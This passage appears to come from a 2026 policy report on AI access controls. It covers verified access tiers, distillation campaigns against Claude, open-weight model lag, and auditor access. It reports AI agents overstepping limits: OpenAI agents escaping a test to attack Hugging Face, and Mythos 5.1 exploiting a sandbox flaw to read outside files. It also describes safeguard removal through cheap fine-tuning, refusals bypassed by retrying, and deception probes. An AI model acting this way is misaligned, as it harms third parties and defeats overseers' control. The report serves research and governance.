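Providers can also reduce false alarms, without verifying everyone, by checking flagged accounts with a second detector. If that detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would narrow the 10,099 flagged accounts to about 98 malicious ones and 10 honest ones. In practice, the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a teacher who asks for examples of malicious software.

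The right response also depends on how certain the provider is of misuse. Sending a doubtful request to a weaker model harms an honest user much less than closing their account. A provider could also ask only flagged customers to verify themselves. Or it could require verification for one dangerous function and leave the rest of the model open, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

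### Verified access in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting its models and more on checking who used them. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It created several levels of access and reserved the most permissive models for customers who passed the strictest checks.

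OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. At this level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's full security functions, and approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier were to get them later. The public could use the model for other work. Before the release, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

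In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model for finding and testing exploitable flaws. OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for people who test systems by attacking them. The company added identity and account security requirements and said thousands of professionals were taking part in Daybreak overall, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

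Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while approved users can get Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions on their kind of work, through separate programmes for security and the life sciences. A biologist approved for advanced biology work still has the usual limits on hacking, so a mistaken approval doesn't remove all the limits.

| Model | Who can use it | What it allows |
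|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | General customers | Most work, but not advanced security tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, full security functions | A few testers, then approved defenders | Advanced defensive work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red customers | Finding flaws and testing whether attackers could exploit them |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General customers | Finding software flaws, but a weaker model handles exploits and professional biology |
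| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved organizations, only in the United States at launch | Professional security or life science work |

These programmes appear to help defenders. TechSpot reports that about 150 organizations with access to an earlier version of Mythos found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. These counts come from the companies and their users, and they don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

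There is less evidence on whether verification keeps attackers out. *Path to Astra* and *Made with Fable 5.1* contain no figures on dishonest applicants who pass the checks or on misuse by approved users. Researchers would need both sets of figures to compare verified access with a strict filter for everyone.

The programmes can also give the provider's own products an advantage. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which searches customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs. An outside developer must qualify for access to the same model before building a competing product on it.

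### Privacy and the people who cannot pass

Verification requires customers to reveal who they are, and monitoring can require the provider to keep what they write. Many hospitals and law firms can't easily let a provider keep their text. Forrester also warned customers that safety monitoring had moved closer to potential government access to their data.

To address this, Anthropic planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages from autumn 2026. Customers store the records in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's system looks for misuse. If someone needs to read the records, the customer normally does so. This could work well for a bank with a dishonest employee, but less well if the customer itself is dishonest.

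Anthropic required 30 days' data storage for its strongest models. Less than three months later, it decided to let eligible companies use Fable 5.1 with no data stored until the new system was ready. The exception protects honest customers' privacy but removes records that Anthropic had considered important for detecting attacks.

Small developers may have more trouble with the checks. A large company has a representative at OpenAI and a security department that can answer questions, whereas a person working alone may have neither. OpenAI lets individuals verify themselves, but it gives the most powerful functions to fewer, more carefully selected users.

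Developers who sell to others face a further problem, because the provider may know them but not their customers. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI said in April that it might limit its more permissive security models when customers used them without data storage or through another company's platform. By December, it was offering GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon can build the necessary checks with OpenAI, but a small gateway is less likely to get that arrangement.

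Access rules can exclude foreign developers, even trustworthy ones. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only organizations in the United States could use it, although the company was working with the government to give others access. A hospital in Kenya that wanted to search its software for flaws could use Fable 5.1, but not Mythos 5.1, which had fewer restrictions.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that even approved defenders are too restricted, and that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, the restrictions may slow down defenders more than attackers.

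The shared hosting organization that Shevlane proposes could reduce some of these burdens. It would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. Applicants might need to prove their identity only once, and a small laboratory wouldn't have to build its own system of checks. But a mistaken rejection could shut an applicant out of many models.

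## Do limits on an interface keep a capability from spreading?

A provider's checks and filters apply only to its own model. Someone the provider blocks may find the same capability in another company's model. That company may have trained its model on the provider's answers (distillation) or developed the capability independently. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without an account that a provider could monitor or ban.

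### How one model learns from another

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The student's developer:

1. writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code;
2. sends them to the teacher and saves the answers;
3. throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works;
4. trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

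For a prompt x and a saved answer made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, the last step adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token with p = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with p = 0.9 adds only 0.1. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

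Some API functions make copying easier. Token probabilities show how likely the teacher was to choose other tokens, so the student learns more from every answer. Written-out reasoning gives the student the steps as well as the result. Providers therefore have a reason to encrypt reasoning even if they aren't trying to keep developers from leaving. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to repeat the ones with high grades.

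The data sets used for distillation can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Distillation can pass on selected skills this way, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power. Providers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

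### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all wanted Claude's reasoning or its skill with code and tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. It also asked for politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

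Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic had to compare many accounts to find the shared payment methods, the coordinated timing and the thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill.

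Price would not have been much of an obstacle. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens and were priced at $15 per million tokens, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, 16 million of them would have cost $240,000, not counting the prompts.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three laboratories with high confidence. It matched technical data from the requests to the laboratories and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also didn't estimate how much the answers improved the laboratories' models.

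OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In September the FBI and two other US agencies issued a joint warning that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three laboratories Anthropic had accused. MeriTalk reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the activity, according to the Associated Press (2026).

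### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. Chen and Li also object that the American warning contained no evidence.

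This reply defends distillation, while Anthropic objects to how the laboratories got the answers. Distillation is legal, but the laboratories allegedly broke Anthropic's ban on training competing models and used false accounts to get around its regional restrictions. Chinese officials came closer to addressing that complaint at a July meeting with American officials, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, Reuters reported.

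The answer also depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical student models, one with the teacher model's answers and one without, but neither side has offered such a comparison.

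If the US official is right, stricter limits on interfaces could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection of distillation improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would depend on other companies' breakthroughs. If the other account is right, limits would make less difference because the laboratories could keep improving without Claude's answers.

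### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

Much of a hosted model's protection comes from classifiers, account monitoring and bans, which run on the provider's servers separately from the model. A student model trained on the hosted model's answers can't learn these safeguards. It could learn to refuse harmful requests if its training examples included refusals, but a developer who wants working code will probably discard those along with other failed answers.

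Anthropic therefore thinks illicit copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards. This prediction is reasonable, but the copier can add its own safety training. If the copier publishes the weights, other people can remove that training.

Tests of Chinese open-weight models have found weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In an earlier AISI test, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal. These results don't prove that distillation was responsible, since a model developed without it could have equally weak safeguards.

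Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21 percent of the models came with an acceptable use policy. Developers rarely disclosed in any standard form whether another model's outputs had shaped theirs, so users could not know where a model's safety behaviour came from.

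### Who benefits from the complaint?

By July 2026 the argument about copying had widened to open-weight models in general. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning politicians about powerful open-weight models, while researchers and start-ups defended such models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li.

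David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Other critics feared that the government would restrict models whose developers had not copied anyone. OpenAI, which has published open-weight models, replied that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for national rules on testing new models.

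Both companies stand to gain from restrictions, because open-weight models are often much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Anthropic also used its findings to defend export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It argued that Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so their success doesn't prove the controls have failed.

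Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its allegations false. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese companies and universities commonly train on American models' answers. This independently supports Anthropic's general claim, but papers that openly describe their methods are not evidence of a network of fraudulent accounts.

To prevent copying, providers may also close interfaces that honest developers use. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, by the Chinese journalist 龙, summarizes an August report by The Information that lists distillation among the pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their APIs, along with safety and their own competing products. A former Anthropic researcher quoted there thinks preventing distillation completely is basically impossible. If so, removing functions will only slow copying,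 and providers should weigh that delay against what their customers lose.

### Marginal risk

Even without distillation, other laboratories eventually develop similar abilities, so the total harm that people could do with a model is a poor measure of what a limit achieves. A better one is marginal risk, the harm that a form of access adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework asks an analyst to:

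- name the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
- estimate the risk that exists without the model;
- identify the defences that exist already;
- show what the model adds to the risk, given those defences;
- consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the framework's steps, often the comparison with existing tools.

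The same reasoning applies to an interface. Suppose attackers using existing tools and open-weight models break into 100 companies a year, and would break into 110 if a provider also opened a certain function. The function's marginal risk is then 10 break-ins a year. If better open-weight models later let attackers break into 108 companies without the function, and the total with it stays at 110, the marginal risk falls to two. Withholding the function then prevents less harm than before, even though attackers break into more companies overall.

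Marginal risk can mislead when many companies make the same comparison in turn. If each of five successive models raises attackers' success rate by 10 percent over the one before, each increase looks modest, but together they raise it by 61 percent. An analyst who compares each new model only with the latest one will miss the total increase.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, used this kind of reasoning to argue that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on solid evidence. It held that even the best models at the time gave criminals "only negligible advantages". In April 2026, however, AISI measured some of its largest jumps yet in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The principle may still be sound, but the evidence on hacking has changed. The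 marginal risk of fully opening such a model now depends on how soon an open-weight model can match it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average lag at about three months.

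Hacking is more relevant to the limits providers impose. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading Chinese models in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even at its release. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open-weight models from most of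 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Newer results suggest that the gap in hacking has not kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the increase from four months to six may not be real. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months in a separate study of 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the joint AISI and CAISI test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models.

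All these figures could understate or overstate the gap. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers prepare their models for tests they know. But evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which may serve them less well than their developers do. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

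The lag also depends on the user's hardware, because most of these models need expensive servers. Epoch found in 2025 that a model small enough for a consumer graphics card matches the best models within about a year. A criminal group that can rent servers may therefore catch up months before a teenager with a gaming computer.

### What a few months are worth

The lag exists because other laboratories need time to train a comparable model. Without limits on the closed model, attackers could use it on the day it came out, and the lag would protect nobody. Limits give defenders a lead during the lag, which AISI calls preparation time. The lead ends when the lag does, or sooner if someone bypasses the limits or steals the weights. It can begin before the public release if the provider gives defenders early access.

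How much defenders gain depends on how fast they repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find a set of flaws in a country's software, and defenders repair a fixed share r of the remaining flaws each month. After L months, the share still open to attack is (1 − r)^L.

| Flaws repaired each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
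| 40% | 13% | 3% |

Defenders who act quickly gain more from a four-month lead than slow ones gain from seven months. For software flaws, governments could therefore achieve more by helping hospitals and water companies install updates than by extending the lead by a few months.

Repairs also show attackers where the flaws are. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a repair before the update reaches users. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. When a closed model helps Firefox's developers find dozens of flaws, the developers have to deliver the updates quickly, or the discoveries may help attackers with a weaker model.

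Some dangers can't be fixed with anything like a software update. If AI made it easier to create a dangerous virus, a limit that delayed attackers by six months might not leave enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine. It would still prevent the attacks that would otherwise have happened in that time. If the next model came with a similar limit, attackers would again have to work with an older model. The benefit lasts as long as providers keep renewing the limits and attackers' access still lags behind.

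The lead is most valuable when the new ability is a large advance on anything already available, defenders can use it first, and they can finish most of the work in time. It is worth little if an open-weight model can already do the same thing. Some restrictions on an interface don't create a lead at all. Withholding a common message format or an export function for conversation histories gains defenders no time, because neither feature makes the model easier to copy or helps another laboratory catch up.

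### Did Hugging Face rely on an open model?

Defenders use open-weight models too, and supporters of openness cite Hugging Face as an example. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026, it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

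The report supports the claim that an open model helped Hugging Face, but not the stronger claim that the company depended on it. Judging the stronger claim would require knowing what work GLM-5.2 did and whether a closed model would have refused that work or done it better. An open model does have advantages in such an emergency, because the company can run it on its own machines without sending passwords and internal records to a provider, and without a classifier flagging the analysis of an attack as an attack. Delangue has an interest in the answer, since his company's business is hosting open models.

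Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. He argued that a criminal group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. He and Delangue could both be right, because Hugging Face has AI engineers who can start using a new model within hours and most hospitals have none.

### Can restriction make things worse?

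Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is too late to restrict powerful hacking abilities to trustworthy people, because open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. The measurements don't fully support this. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But Uren's advice that organizations prepare now is just as sound if closed models are a few months ahead.

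Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access can increase risk by driving people to use AI where nobody can observe them. Many countries have no hardware for training advanced models. If their developers can't get a model legally, they may turn to informal resellers or less careful suppliers. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools.

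These examples show that people evade restrictions. To show that evasion outweighs the misuse that restrictions prevent, Gomes would need to compare the two. The employees in the survey were mostly looking for a convenient tool, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people who want to attack a power station would act.

His point about fine-tuning applies more directly to interfaces. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights secret does not help much if the interface lets customers retrain the model without checks.

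*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It accepts that open-weight models have not yet caused a widespread catastrophe, but argues that waiting for one is too dangerous because nobody can recall a published model. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish, whereas AI Frontiers puts it on those who want to restrict.

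They acknowledge a practical weakness in their proposal: one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. A tiered system would therefore work only if the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, took part. A provider can limit its own interface without such an agreement, but this keeps a capability from spreading only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

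Gomes and Özcan disagree less about interfaces than about weights. Gomes objects to restriction without supervised alternatives, and he expects monitored and subsidized cloud services to keep more users where auditors can see them. An interface open to ordinary developers, with checks only for the most dangerous functions, would be one such alternative. It would give fewer honest users a reason to go elsewhere, and determined attackers would still have to get around the checks or wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

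## What access do outside researchers and auditors need?

The checks that slow down attackers also hinder people testing whether a model is safe. A researcher testing whether Claude will help with a break-in sends the same requests as a criminal, so the provider may block the requests or ban the account. Providers also supply most of the published figures on how well their own safeguards work, and to verify them, outsiders often need more access than ordinary customers have.

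### Why outsiders find what providers miss

People who did not build a system may look for faults in places its makers never considered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against such blind spots as a reason for inviting outside testers. In 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and METR worked out how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. An outside tester also saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates the incident as low in severity.

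In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 experts to discuss AI openness and safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report on that meeting, argues that openness lets independent people examine a system and build their own protections. It compares AI with security tools that help both attackers and defenders. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most security specialists think that publishing such tools helps defenders more, because attackers often get them anyway. That reasoning is weaker for a new AI model that attackers can't yet match. The meeting also dealt mainly with open models, and its organizers already favoured openness.

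One of the report's examples does concern hosted models. Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a filter recognizes harmful text. If the API answers only "harmful" or "harmless", the auditor can test the filter only at the strictness the provider has chosen. If it returns a score for each text, the auditor can rank the texts and calculate the average precision over every possible setting:

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) × P_n.

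Here R_n is the share of all harmful texts that appear among the n highest-scoring texts, and P_n is the share of those n texts that are harmful. If four texts rank as harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1. François and colleagues note that developers could not calculate this for GPT-4 because its API did not return the necessary scores.

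Some limits on testing remain even with more access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

### How much access is enough?

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish what safety researchers need. They collected papers that five AI organizations had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and kept the 66 that were relevant. They recorded the access each paper had used and interviewed 12 researchers. They distinguish five kinds:

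- Sampling: sending prompts automatically and receiving answers, sometimes with token probabilities.
- Fine-tuning, either on chosen examples or with a chosen system of rewards.
- Inspecting: reading the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.
- Modifying: changing those numbers, for example setting one part to zero to see what the model can no longer do.
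- Background: information about the training and the data, and access to related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Minimally sufficient access is the least access a project needs. For example, a researcher can count refusals by sampling the model's outputs, so handing over the weights would add risk without improving the count.

Of the 66 papers, 32 studied models that the researchers' own organization had built, 22 studied open models, and only 6 relied entirely on an API. None of the 25 papers on models' internal workings relied on an API alone. These counts leave out any projects that researchers gave up for lack of access, because those projects produced no papers. In the interviews, though, seven researchers, all at universities, said that access was a major factor in which projects they pursued.

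Missing information can also spoil a finished study. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never had this training. Bucknall and Trager therefore propose a research API that offers token probabilities, fine-tuning, versions that stay available, families of related models, and more information about the models. Ordinary customers can't count on all of these in late 2026. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

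They also found that sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard for audits. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal numbers and fine-tune it. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, training records and the provider's own test results.

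Rare failures illustrate the problem with queries alone. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, an auditor who sends n independent prompts will see no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, given in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, answers of 1,000 tokens would cost:

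| Failure rate | Answers needed | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $150,000 |

White-box access can shorten an auditor's search for prompts that cause failures. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use them to guide the search. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when asked.

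Bucknall co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions are compatible. A researcher with a narrow question can say in advance which functions they need to answer it. An auditor judging a whole model is looking for failures that nobody has described yet, so it is much harder to set a minimum level of access in advance.

### Three tasks and the risks they create

| Research question | Access needed | Main risk |
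|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Automated prompts, a fixed version, a comparison version without safeguards | Someone misuses the unprotected version |
| Can customers train the safeguards away? | Fine-tuning, versions from before and after safety training | The experiment creates an unsafe model |
| Does the model conceal what it is doing? | Reasoning text, activations, the ability to change them | Secrets about the model's design leak |

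Testing only the public version of a model can mislead researchers who study refusals. A refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and the two can fail in different ways. Access to an unprotected version lets researchers measure what each safeguard contributes.

Such tests can go wrong, especially with capable agents. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some of these evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards. Excluding outsiders would not remove the danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test.

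To study fine-tuning, a researcher measures how often the model gives harmful answers, trains it on a few examples, and measures again. Because the provider hosts the altered model, it can restrict who uses it and delete it afterwards. A provider could therefore keep fine-tuning available to approved researchers even if it considers fine-tuning too risky to sell to everyone.

The question about concealment seems to require the most sensitive access. One method is to train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations. The researcher records activations from honest and deceptive answers and adjusts the probe to tell them apart. For a set of activations h, a simple probe calculates

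p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w and b are the numbers learned from the examples. Bucknall and Trager point out that the researcher may not need to see h. The provider could run the probe on its own servers and return only the probability. It would have to limit what such programs can return, though, because a program that can output any number could output the activations themselves.

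### Permission to test

Researchers also need to know that the provider won't ban or sue them. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported, examined the access that OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection offered. The companies decided who got into their research programmes, so they could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They could also suspend researchers for breaking the terms of service during a test, and few had an adequate appeals process.

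Some companies promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought these promises might be too narrow to stop legal fears from discouraging research. They recommend a comprehensive safe harbour, which would protect people who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. They also recommend that companies offer cheaper API access, faster appeals for researchers and stable model versions, and publish information on how people use the models.

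The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, meets some of these demands. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written-out reasoning of both. This promise doesn't apply to models at least as safe as one already assessed. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or publications, provided the evaluators follow rules such as respecting user data and reporting flaws responsibly.

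Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code, among other rules. The company lets outside evaluators test models with safety training, models without it, or both. But under the code, companies set their own criteria for choosing evaluators. A student who tests a public chatbot without being selected still depends mainly on the provider's terms.

### What Anthropic restricted in June 2026

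In June 2026, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, complained that Anthropic had "rug pulled" his access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" (Fortune, 2026). He was objecting to the hidden filter in Fable 5. The original system card, which Lambert quotes in Interconnects, describes limits on requests about developing leading language models, such as designing AI chips or systems for large-scale training. Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to these requests by changing the user's prompt, the model's activations or a small number of its weights. The card does not describe withdrawing researchers' accounts or the model itself.

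This could still have damaged research, because scientists could not have told whether a model lacked an ability or the ability had been suppressed. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would obstruct academic work.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the limits visible but would have preferred no limits on AI research at all. Anthropic's corrected *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the chat program now passes restricted requests to an Opus model and tells the user. The API blocks them and gives a reason, unless the developer has chosen to switch to another model automatically. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore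 trust.

### What became of the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator with that access could follow a model's training and question the people responsible for it, whereas a tester with only API access can observe just the model's behavior.

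Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

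The right to publish was also in dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

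On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data or protected conversations with lawyers, and generally can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove details in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

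OpenAI's programme began after it dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

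- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
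- Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

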